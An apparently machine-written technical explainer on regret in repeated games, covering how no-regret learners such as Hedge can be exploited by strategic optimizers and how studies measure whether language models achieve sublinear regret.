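# Language-model agents as no-regret learners and as shapers of other learners

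## What is regret, and how does a language model learn during a game?

In a repeated game, the same players choose actions round after round, and each can see what happened in earlier rounds. Economists use such games to study bargaining, price competition and cooperation, and computer scientists use them to study programs that learn alongside other learning programs. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to study large language models, which are programs, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a typical experiment, the researchers give the model the record of play so far, ask for its next action, and compare its earnings with those of simple learning rules that mathematicians understand well.

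Much of this work relies on regret, the gap between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Low regret is a modest standard, since the player only has to keep up with strategies that never change action, but a good deal of theory depends on it. That theory covers where play settles when everyone has low regret, and how a player can profit by predicting how another learns. A language model can be either the predictable learner or the player predicting another's learning.

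### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone), although both players would earn 3 points instead of 1 if they cooperated. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that repeating the game endlessly adds equilibria in which the players cooperate, but that agents that learn separately by trial and error have trouble reaching them.

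In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the two choices are the same and loses a point if they differ.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

One player's gain is always the other's loss, and a player who always shows the same side of the coin can be exploited. In equilibrium, both players pick a side at random with equal odds and earn 0 on average. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) have language models play the same game as hide-and-seek, where the seeker gains if the two choices match and the hider gains if they differ.

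### External regret

Write u(a, b) for a player's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays b, and write a_t and b_t for the actions the two actually chose in round t. The player's external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max_a Σ_t u(a, b_t) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

where both sums run over all T rounds. The left-hand term is what the best single fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves; the right-hand term is what the player earned. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, write the definition in payoffs like this. Many papers use losses instead, which flips the signs and leaves the number unchanged.

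Suppose that in ten rounds of matching pennies, the opponent shows heads seven times and the matcher matches four times. The matcher wins four points and loses six, for a total of −2. Playing heads every round would have won seven points and lost three, for a total of +4, while playing tails every round would have scored −4. The best fixed action is heads, so the regret is 4 − (−2) = 6, or 0.6 per round.

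If the matcher kept falling 0.6 per round short of the best fixed side, its regret would be 60 after 100 rounds and 600 after 1,000, and it would have learned nothing useful. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that R(T)/T shrinks toward zero. Regret that grows like the square root of T, for example, might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, which is 0.1 and then 0.01 per round. A no-regret learner guarantees sublinear regret whatever the opponent does. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of moves in an endless game, so an experiment of a few dozen rounds can suggest that a model is a no-regret learner but can't prove it.

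Regret can also be negative, as *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) notes. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails. Over ten rounds, playing the same side every time earns 0, while a matcher who anticipates the pattern from the start earns 10, so their regret is −10.

One drawback of the formula is that it holds the opponent's moves fixed, even when the opponent would have responded differently to other play. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate for ten rounds, and one of them uses tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move). The other player earns 30. Always defecting against those ten cooperative moves would have earned 40, so its regret is 10. But if it had always defected, tit-for-tat would have defected from round two onward, and the player would have earned only 4 +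 9 × 1 = 13. With these payoffs, a player's external regret is exactly the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A player can therefore have both high regret and high earnings, and to bring its regret per round close to zero, it must stop cooperating almost entirely.

### The simple learners

The experiments repeatedly use the rules below, either as benchmarks for the language model or as its opponents. U(a) is the total payoff that action a would have earned so far against the opponent's actual moves.

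| Rule | What the player does after each round |
|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | Play the action with the largest U(a) |
| Hedge (multiplicative weights) | Play each action with probability proportional to exp(η·U(a)), for a step size η |
| Follow-the-regularized-leader | Choose the probabilities p that maximize Σ_a p(a)·U(a) minus a penalty on lopsided p |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | Add a fresh random number to each U(a), then play the action with the largest sum |
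| Fictitious play | Estimate how often the opponent plays each action, then play the best response to those frequencies |
| Q-learning | For the action just played, Q(a) ← Q(a) + α·(payoff − Q(a)); usually play the action with the largest Q |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | Repeat the last action if it did well, switch if it did badly |

After the ten rounds above, U(heads) is +4 and U(tails) is −4. Follow-the-leader shows heads with certainty, while Hedge with η = 0.2 shows heads with about 83% probability. A larger η brings Hedge closer to follow-the-leader.

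Four of these rules are closely related, as *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains. Hedge is follow-the-regularized-leader with a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Follow-the-perturbed-leader gives the same probabilities as Hedge when its noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Without the penalty, follow-the-regularized-leader becomes follow-the-leader, and so does follow-the-perturbed-leader without the noise. In a two-player game, fictitious play also picks the same action as follow-the-leader if the player starts with no prior beliefs, because an action's average payoff against the opponent's past frequencies is U(a) divided by the number of rounds. Fictitious play keeps a record of how often the opponent has played each action, whereas follow-the-leader keeps only the total payoff of each of its own actions.

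Q-learning and win-stay/lose-shift are cruder, and neither models the opponent. Q-learning, in the simple form shown, updates only the value of the action it took and gives older payoffs less weight. Fuller versions keep separate values for each situation, such as each combination of moves in the last round, and add an estimate of future payoffs. Win-stay/lose-shift uses only the last round.

### Why a low-regret player has to randomize

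Follow-the-leader fails badly against an opponent who knows the rule. In matching pennies, that opponent can predict which side the matcher will show next and show the other, so the matcher loses every round and has a total of −T after T rounds. "Always heads" and "always tails" have opposite totals, so the better of them totals at least 0, and the matcher's regret is at least T. Win-stay/lose-shift fails in the same way.

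*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) extends this problem to every deterministic rule under the name of Cover's impossibility result. No deterministic rule can guarantee sublinear regret against an adversary who knows the rule, because the adversary can always compute its next move. Follow-the-leader can do badly even when the costs are fixed in advance. Park and colleagues show this with a textbook schedule for two actions. In round one, the first action costs 5 and the second costs nothing. From round two on, a cost of 10 alternates between the actions, starting with the second. Follow-the-leader then always picks the action that is about to cost 10. After 101 rounds it has lost at least 1,000, while always playing the second action would have lost 500.

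Hedge avoids this because it plays two actions with nearly equal probability when their totals are close. An opponent who knows the probabilities still doesn't know which action Hedge will draw. Its regret grows at most on the order of √(T log A), where A is the number of actions. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) restates this classical bound.

With random sampling switched off, a language model is in effect a deterministic rule, so some sequence of payoffs will give it linear regret however capable it is. That sequence may not arise in practice. Experimenters can also avoid the problem by asking the model for probabilities and drawing the action themselves. Park and colleagues ask for a distribution over actions by default.

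### What the player sees after each round

All the rules that use U(a) require the payoff that every action would have earned, including those the player didn't take. This is called full-information feedback. Under bandit feedback, the player learns only what its own action earned.

With bandit feedback, a player has to try actions partly to learn about them, which adds to its regret. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives a regret bound on the order of √(K T log K) for K actions and T rounds, larger than Hedge's by a factor of √K. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 480 against 152, constant factors aside. The usual method is to run Hedge on estimated payoffs. If the player took an action with probability one quarter and earned 3, it divides 3 by one quarter and records 12 for that action and 0 for the rest. These estimates are far off in any one round but correct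 on average, as long as every action keeps some chance of being played.

In the two small games here, the distinction between full and bandit feedback doesn't matter for a player who has the payoff table. A payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma can only mean that the other player cooperated, and the player can then look up what the other action would have earned. Bandit feedback is therefore a handicap only when the table is hidden. Hiding the table doesn't always produce bandit feedback, though. In Park and colleagues' games, the models never see the payoff table, but after each round they receive the payoff of every action they could have taken.

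### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

A language model can change its play in two ways. The faster is in-context learning, in which the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same and any adaptation comes from the text in its prompt. Before each round, Park and colleagues put the whole history of payoffs into the prompt and ask for the next round's probabilities, without explaining how to use the history or mentioning regret. What the model learned is lost when the game ends unless someone copies the record into the next prompt.

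Because every prompt repeats everything before it, the total text a model processes grows with the square of the game's length, so for games of 500 rounds Park and colleagues replaced the history with the running total for each action. Hedge needs only these totals, but they omit the order of events, so a model given only totals cannot detect that its opponent alternates between actions.

The slower way to learn is through changes to the weights. After a batch of games, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that actions that led to higher payoffs become more likely, and the change carries over to every later game. Weis and colleagues study agents that learn both ways, adapting within a game of 100 rounds while training changes their weights across games. These agents are small neural networks that read the record of play, not language models. Training of this kind can also reward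 an agent for influencing what the other player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined which of the simple rules in-context learning resembles by fitting candidate rules to the choices of models tested between August and October 2025. In one of its games, which lasts 150 rounds, the model plays an employee who works or shirks while a programmed employer decides whether to inspect. For DeepSeek's chat model under a plain prompt, a reward-learning rule of the Q-learning type fitted best, but it still described the model's behavior very poorly. In simulation, the rule chose to work in 66% of rounds, whereas the model had done so in 1.4%. The model was hardly learning at all, as it changed its action in only 0.4% of rounds.

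When the prompt told the same model to predict the employer's move before choosing, fictitious play fitted best, and the simulation switched actions about as often as the model did (39.6% against 39.3%). GPT-5, with no such instruction, came closest to a rule that also estimates how the player's own move will affect the employer's next one, but it switched in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% for the simulated rule. The best-fitting rule therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and the best of the candidate rules may still describe the play poorly.

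### When every player has low regret

If every player's external regret is sublinear, the distribution of action combinations they have played approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action before the combination is drawn.

Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, and so do many distributions in which the players' actions are correlated. Ha shows that the distance from equilibrium, meaning the most any player could gain by such a switch, equals the largest regret among the players divided by T. If regret grows like √T, this distance shrinks like 1/√T. Optimistic Hedge, a variant that counts the latest round twice as a prediction of the next, has faster rates that hold only if every player uses it. Ha proves that each player's regret then grows only like log T, and *A Horizon-Independent Regret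 Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't grow with T.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be bad for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to always defecting gains one point for every round in which it would have cooperated, so the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player earns 1 point per round. Low external regret also doesn't determine the outcome when only one player follows a learning rule and the other plans around it. That case requires a stricter measure, swap regret, which checks separately for each action whether another would have earned more in the rounds where it was played. It also requires a different benchmark, the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn per round by committing to a strategy to which the other best responds.

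## How much can a strategic player take from an opponent that learns?

Researchers call the player who plans against another's learning rule the optimizer, and the other player the learner. How much the optimizer can gain depends heavily on the game. In zero-sum games, a learner with low regret gives away almost nothing per round. In other games, the optimizer can earn far more than it could by committing to any fixed strategy, even when the learner has no external regret.

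### Zero-sum games

The value V of a zero-sum game is the most the optimizer can guarantee itself per round by choosing its probabilities well. A strategy that guarantees V is called a max-min strategy. In matching pennies, V is 0, and the max-min strategy is to pick each side with equal probability.

Against a learner the optimizer may do better than V, but the learner's regret limits how much. Take any T rounds and look at how often the optimizer played each action. No set of frequencies earns more than V against every reply, so the learner had at least one action that would have held the optimizer to V or less per round. Playing that action throughout would have earned the learner at least −T·V. The learner actually earned the total of its best fixed action minus its regret R(T), which is at least −T·V − R(T). The optimizer earned the same amount with the opposite sign, so

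optimizer's total ≤ T·V + R(T)

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved the same cap for constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. If the learner's regret is sublinear, the optimizer's average surplus per round over the value of the game shrinks toward zero. Ignoring constant factors, the cap against Hedge in matching pennies is roughly 26 points over 1,000 rounds (0.026 per round) and 263 over 100,000 (0.0026 per round).

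An optimizer may not be able to collect that much. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied an optimizer who knows the payoffs and the learner's exact rule, which is follow-the-regularized-leader with a constant step size η. They found two ways for the optimizer to profit from this learner.

The simpler way is for the optimizer to keep playing a max-min strategy. The learner initially gives weight to every action, and the optimizer earns more than the value of the game until the learner stops playing the bad ones. The total extra gain is proportional to the number of bad actions divided by the learning rate η, so a learner with a smaller η loses more. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this method gains nothing extra because every reply to the max-min strategy does equally well.

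The other way is to alternate. Suppose Hedge plays the matcher with η = 0.2, and the optimizer, who wants the coins to differ, shows heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. In round one Hedge has no record and picks at random, so the optimizer earns 0 on average. Heads then has a total of +1 and tails −1, so in round two Hedge shows heads with 60% probability. The optimizer shows tails and earns about 0.2 on average, the totals return to zero, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds the optimizer has about 99 points. Hedge would have broken even by always showing heads or always showing tails, so its regret is also about 99, equal to the optimizer's gain.

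The gain from alternating grows like ηT and the gain from waiting grows like 1/η, so a learner that lowers η to reduce the first raises the second. The best it can do is set η near 1/√T, which leaves both on the order of √T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove that alternating gives the strategic player a surplus in most games with random payoffs. With three actions per player, their theorem covers at least 59% of such games, but the surplus it guarantees is less than a millionth of ηT. The theorem therefore shows how the surplus grows with the length of the game, but gives little information about its size in any particular game.

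Real learners often work from noisy estimates of their payoffs and reduce their step size as they go. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, found that this protects the learner only against an optimizer that repeats one strategy. Under their conditions on the noise, such an optimizer earns at most a fixed total surplus, however long the game lasts. An optimizer that varies its play can still earn a surplus on the order of √T over T rounds when the step size falls like 1/√t. One way to do this requires a good estimate of the mixture of actions the learner settles on, and some strategy must beat that mixture.

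They also show that the optimizer's surplus exactly equals the learner's regret minus whatever the optimizer loses because its average play differs from max-min. In the alternating example, the optimizer's average play is half heads and half tails, so this loss is zero. With any lasting bias toward one side, the optimizer would lose a fixed amount per round, which would eventually exceed a no-regret learner's regret per round because that regret shrinks toward zero.

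### A game in which no regret is not enough

The argument for the cap in zero-sum games fails in other games, because a bound on the learner's losses no longer limits the optimizer's gains. The natural benchmark is then the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer can earn by announcing its strategy first. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, because the learner defects whatever the optimizer announces.

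Deng and colleagues show that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant (an action is redundant if some mix of the others always does at least as well). The optimizer plays the Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one. If the learner kept choosing other replies, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it can choose them in only a vanishing share of rounds.

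Some learners let the optimizer earn more than this. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind another's. In the formal definition, which Deng and colleagues take from earlier work on auctions, an action that trails another by more than γT gets probability at most γ, for some γ that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Hedge, the usual version of Hedge for bandit feedback, and follow-the-perturbed-leader are all mean-based.

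Deng and colleagues prove their point with a game in which the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three. Here is the game with one payoff set to 0.1 and the optimizer's payoff listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer earns something positive only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to playing Down with probability above one half, the learner prefers Middle and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Down with probability one half or less, it earns at most 0 on average even when the learner plays Right. The optimizer can secure 0 by always playing Up, because the learner's best reply is then Left.

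Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, the learner uses follow-the-leader, and the optimizer plays Up for the first 500 rounds and Down for the rest. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned by that point.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

Left has the highest total payoff until about round 550, when Right overtakes it. Middle is the best reply to Down, which the optimizer plays from round 501 onward, but it starts so far behind that it catches up only when the game ends. The optimizer earns 0 per round while the learner plays Left, then 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, when the learner plays Right. Its total is about 900, or 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

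The learner earns 50 points from Left while the optimizer plays Up, loses them in the 50 rounds after the switch, and earns nothing from Right, so its total is about 0. Always playing Middle or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450 points. No fixed action would have done better, so the learner's external regret is about 0. But Middle would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right.

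The optimizer's gain comes from the order of its moves. It played Up and Down equally often, but if it had mixed them evenly at random from the start, it would have earned at most 0 on average.

Follow-the-leader is not a no-regret learner, so we can test the same schedule on Hedge, which is. With η = 0.1, the optimizer earns about 730 points on average by direct calculation, and Hedge's external regret is about 5. The optimizer earns less early on, while Hedge still gives weight to Middle and Right, but Hedge's no-regret guarantee doesn't prevent the rest of the optimizer's gains.

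### Why swap regret caps the optimizer

Swap regret captures the mistake that external regret does not, because it is calculated separately for each action. In the 1,000-round game, replacing Right with Middle would gain 450 and replacing Left would gain nothing, so the learner's swap regret is about 450. If the optimizer stretched its schedule over a longer game, this regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

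Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose swap regret is sublinear, an optimizer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that vanishes as the game goes on. We can see why if we group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Left, for example, the optimizer used Up and Down in some proportion. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Left was close to a best reply to that proportion. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn from any mix to which the learner's action is a best reply, so the optimizer averaged little or no more than that value in those rounds. The same holds for Middle and Right, and therefore for the whole game.

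In the worked game, the argument fails for Right because the learner played Right only against Down, when Middle was a better response. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Middle for most of the second half, and the optimizer would have lost at least about 900 points with the same schedule instead of earning 900.

Low external regret is enough to protect a learner from this kind of exploitation when it has only two actions. The only replacement that external regret doesn't already cover is swapping the two actions, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other, so it is small when both of those are. Experiments on two-action games such as the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies therefore can't show whether a learner with low external regret would be safe in larger games. Park and colleagues measured external regret in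 language models, and a low figure gives no such protection once a model has three or more actions.

Blum and Mansour's standard construction gives a learner low swap regret by running a separate no-regret learner for each action, each responsible for the rounds in which that action was played. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) report in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* that the resulting regret is on the order of √(T·A log A) for A actions over T rounds. That is √A times Hedge's external regret, the same increase as in moving from full to bandit feedback.

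In games with too many strategies to list, such as those with many stages, keeping full swap regret low is computationally intractable. Anagnostides and colleagues instead use a weaker measure, profile swap regret. Other researchers introduced it in 2025 and showed that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when it keeps this regret low. The algorithm from Anagnostides and colleagues does so, and it also limits linear swap regret, which considers only replacements that follow a linear formula, to the order of d√T, where d is the dimension of the strategy set. The algorithm needs a preparatory step that may be slow.

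### Several learners at once

*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value per round. The usual definition of that value assumes that the learners settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves once the optimizer has announced its strategy, which no-regret learners needn't do. The paper instead uses a correlated Stackelberg value, in which the learners play a correlated equilibrium (one where their choices can depend on each other), and proves that the optimizer can always get at least that much per round.

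Learners also lose some protection when there are several of them. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider a marketplace owner facing several sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. They call the sellers' algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner, whatever its payoffs, does no better by adapting over time than by committing to one mixed strategy. With a single seller, the non-manipulable no-regret algorithms are exactly those with no swap regret. With several sellers who can't share random numbers, the group can be manipulable even if each algorithm has no swap regret.

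Learners who randomize separately can still end up with correlated play. If two of them both choose one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds, their choices are correlated over the whole game. The owner can adapt its play to bring about combinations of actions that no single fixed strategy of its own would have produced.

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that close this gap. The learners steer the average record of play toward outcomes in which they are in a Nash equilibrium with each other, given what the owner does. They need to know one another's payoffs but not the owner's. The joint guarantee holds only if all of them follow the prescribed algorithm, and each has to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No one knows an efficient way to do that in general, and Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithms with both properties would provide one. The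 guarantee is therefore mostly theoretical for large groups of learners.

### What the optimizer has to know and compute

The optimizer in the 1,000-round game knew the learner's payoffs and learning rule. An optimizer that doesn't know the payoffs has to find the Stackelberg strategy by trying strategies and watching how the learner responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that this is always possible against a no-regret learner but can be extremely slow. In one family of games with M actions, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with M against any no-swap-regret learner, but at least exponentially against mean-based learners.

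The worked game suggests why. After 500 rounds of Up, the optimizer would have to play Down for another 500 before a follow-the-leader learner revealed that its best reply to Down is Middle. If each new experiment has to last as long as everything before it, the game doubles in length each time, and ten experiments after the first round take it past 1,000 rounds. So a mean-based learner is easier to exploit if the optimizer already knows its payoffs, but those payoffs are harder to learn by playing against it.

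Handina and colleagues ask how much outside advice would help the optimizer when each player knows only its own payoffs. The advice might be a simulator that predicts the learner's next mixed strategy from the history, or a guess at the learner's payoff table. The optimizer computes the Stackelberg strategy that would be right if the advice were true. The advice's error is how much less this strategy earns against the real learner's best reply than the true Stackelberg strategy would, so a payoff table can have many wrong entries and still count as perfect advice.

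A good enough simulator reduces the number of rounds the optimizer needs from exponential to polynomial in the number of actions. The result applies when the learner's regret stays low throughout the game, not just at the end, the Stackelberg strategy is unique, and each possible reply by the learner is the best response to a reasonable share of the optimizer's strategies.

Handina and colleagues prove that an optimizer using a predicted payoff table can't, in general, guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when the table is roughly right and low regret when it is wrong. Their algorithm guarantees the optimizer at least what it would earn in some coarse correlated equilibrium, and strictly more against some learners. This guarantee is weak because those equilibria include very poor outcomes.

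The best schedule can be too hard to compute, even with complete knowledge. A mean-based learner's next move depends on its running totals, so Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's task as steering a point through a space with one coordinate for each of the learner's actions. The learner plays the action with the largest coordinate, and each move by the optimizer pushes the point in some direction. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path.

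*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that any efficient optimizer will, in some games, fall short of the best sequence of moves by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even if the optimizer can randomize, and it holds for every deterministic learner that meets a slightly strengthened version of the mean-based condition. Earlier results this strong covered only Hedge and optimizers that couldn't randomize.

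The proof turns a problem known to be hard into a game. The problem is to pick as many points as possible from a network without picking two that are connected. In the game, the optimizer has to give up some payoff to prepare a point before it can collect a reward from it, and extra learner actions limit the reward when it has prepared two connected points. An optimizer that always came close to the best sequence of actions would also solve the original problem.

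The hardness result relies on games whose number of actions grows with the length of the game. It doesn't apply to a game with two actions against three, where half a page of arithmetic is enough to find a strategy that beats the Stackelberg value. It also doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimizer can play its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round and fall short of the best possible schedule by no more than the learner's regret.

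### Opponents who react

Both external and swap regret hold the other player's moves fixed. Against tit-for-tat, they therefore assign high regret to a player who cooperates and earns well, and low regret to one who does badly. Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection has no external regret but earns only 103 points, while constant cooperation would have earned 300.

Policy regret corrects for this by letting the opponent respond to the alternative. For a player choosing among actions a, it is

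P(T) = max_a Σ_t u(a, b_t(a)) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

where b_t(a) is what the opponent would have played in round t if the player had chosen a in every round before it. The two measures rank the strategies in opposite orders.

| Strategy against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 103 | 0 | 197 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 100 | 0 |

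The difference matters as much for an optimizer. In the 1,000-round game, the optimizer's external regret is zero, because always playing Down would also have earned 900 against the moves the learner actually made. But if the optimizer had actually played Down from the start, follow-the-leader would have switched to Middle after the first round, and the optimizer would have lost nearly 2,000 points. External regret doesn't capture the difference between these two plans, because the schedule's whole value comes from its effect on the learner's later moves.

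Researchers first defined policy regret for a single decision-maker whose environment remembers their recent choices, and later extended it to repeated games. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out two weaknesses of the version for games. It compares the player only with fixed actions, so it doesn't measure how well a strategy such as tit-for-tat would have done. Its guarantees also assume that opponents hardly respond to recent moves, which excludes opponents who play tit-for-tat.

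Liu and colleagues instead propose Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret), which compares the player's total earnings with the most it could have earned by changing its whole sequence of strategies, given that the other players would react to the resulting history. The alternative strategies may also react to the history and change over time. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays 0.2 per round and mutual cooperation pays 0.6. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, and their external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, but their RP-Regret is sublinear.

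A measure this demanding is often impossible to keep low. An opponent might cooperate forever if the player's first move was the right one and defect forever if it wasn't. No learning rule can identify the right move in advance, and a wrong first move can't be corrected later. Limiting the opponent's memory to one round doesn't help, because the opponent can store the information in its own behaviour, for example by defecting whenever it defected in the previous round.

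Liu and colleagues therefore prove that sublinear RP-Regret is possible only if the strategies in the comparison don't change too quickly and both they and the opponents have imperfect memories. Their algorithms require a more specific limit on memory. In one version, the effect of earlier events on a player's probabilities must fade exponentially over the rounds.

How restrictive this is depends on the algorithm. The simplest one evaluates changes to the player's strategy in only one round at a time. Its guarantee for two players requires that the opponent's probability of taking any action differ by at most a factor of 8/7 between histories. An opponent who cooperates half the time after one history could cooperate at most about 56% of the time after any other. Tit-for-tat varies far more than that, even in a version that makes frequent mistakes.

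Another algorithm's regret guarantee allows opponents to react much more strongly, as long as they remember a limited number of rounds, give every action some minimum probability and change their strategies slowly. A tit-for-tat player who errs one time in ten meets those conditions. But halving the average regret takes at least 16 times as many rounds, and the update uses the opponent's probabilities after every possible recent history, most of which a player never sees in a single game.

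## Do language models have low regret when they see every action's payoff?

Full information is the easiest setting for testing a language model's regret, because the model never has to try an action just to learn its payoff. Park and colleagues ran this test in 2024, mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mixtral for comparison. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the scores are out of date. The test methods and failure cases are still more useful, since anyone testing a current model would face the same problems.

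GPT-4 usually did about as well as Hedge when the losses varied at random or followed a trend. It did badly when whichever action it favoured was given a high loss. The evidence for the good results is weaker than it looks, because a player whose regret grows linearly can pass the two statistical tests behind it.

### The test

The standard prompt described a decision problem lasting 25 rounds, in which the model's goal was to maximize its total expected reward. In each round the model gave a probability for each action and then saw what every action would have earned. The prompt also specified that an outside system set the rewards and that the model's choices didn't affect them. Park and colleagues calculated regret from the stated probabilities, so randomness in drawing an action didn't affect it.

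GPT-4's regret stayed about the same when the researchers removed the worked example or the number of rounds from the prompt, and when they added advice to reason step by step, explore early and commit later.

Most of the tests used two actions, with losses between 0 and 10, and four kinds of sequence.

| Sequence | Loss of each action |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Drawn each round from a range that stays fixed for the whole game |
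| Gaussian | A fixed average plus random noise |
| Linear trend | Moves in a straight line from one random value to another |
| Sine trend | Rises and falls in a regular wave |

The benchmarks were Hedge (follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy penalty) and follow-the-perturbed-leader with Gaussian noise. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than either, although the researchers had tuned both. GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse. For longer games of 100 or 200 rounds, the researchers used GPT-4o because it was cheaper, and regret still appeared sublinear in most cases.

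Three of the four sequences, however, are easy even for follow-the-leader, which is not a no-regret learner. When losses lie between 0 and 10, its regret can't exceed 10 points for each change of leader. With a linear trend, the lead can change at most once after the first round, so follow-the-leader's regret never exceeds 20, however long the game lasts. In the uniform and Gaussian sequences, one action is better on average and soon takes a permanent lead, unless the two averages are nearly equal. Only the sine trend could keep changing the leader. Low regret on the three easy sequences is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against an opponent who is trying to exploit it.

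Park and colleagues also measured dynamic regret, which compares the player with the best action in each round instead of the best fixed action. When losses drifted slowly over 25 rounds, GPT-4's dynamic regret averaged 12.6, compared with 36.6 for a version of Hedge that periodically restarts to forget old data. When the losses flipped abruptly at three random times, GPT-4 averaged 30.0 and the restarting Hedge averaged 36.5, a small difference given how widely results varied between sequences.

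The models' explanations show that they tended to add up or average past rewards and to keep some randomness in their choices. In a published example, one action had paid about 3.5 points more than the other in each of five rounds. The model gave the better action a probability of 80%, explaining that this would make its play unpredictable to its opponent. On average, it would earn about 0.7 points a round less than if it always chose the better action. Hedge with a step size of 0.2 would have given that action a probability of about 97%. If the gap persisted, Hedge's probability would keep rising, whereas a model that stayed at 80% would have linear regret.

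### Can the tests recognize sublinear regret?

Sublinear regret describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. Park and colleagues knew of no established way to check for it in a finite game, so they devised two tests.

The trend-checking test counts how often the average regret per round, R(t)/t, fell from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, 17 or more falls out of 24 would occur less than 3.2% of the time, and 21 or more less than 0.014% of the time. A low p-value is therefore evidence that average regret is falling.

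The regression test assumes that regret grows like t^β and estimates β by fitting a straight line to log R(t) against log t. Regret counts as sublinear if β is below 1. Hedge's worst-case guarantee corresponds to β = 0.5.

Suppose a player loses 5 points at the start and 0.1 points in every round, so its regret after t rounds is 0.1t + 5. Its regret grows linearly, but its average regret, 0.1 + 5/t, falls every round. Over 25 rounds, the player passes the trend test with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The exponent fitted to its regret is about 0.13 over 25 rounds and 0.60 over 500, even though the true long-run exponent is 1.

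Every learner starts out knowing nothing about the losses, so high regret early on, followed by smaller but steady regret, is a natural pattern for one that never quite settles on the best action. Its average regret may fall only because the early regret is spread over more rounds.

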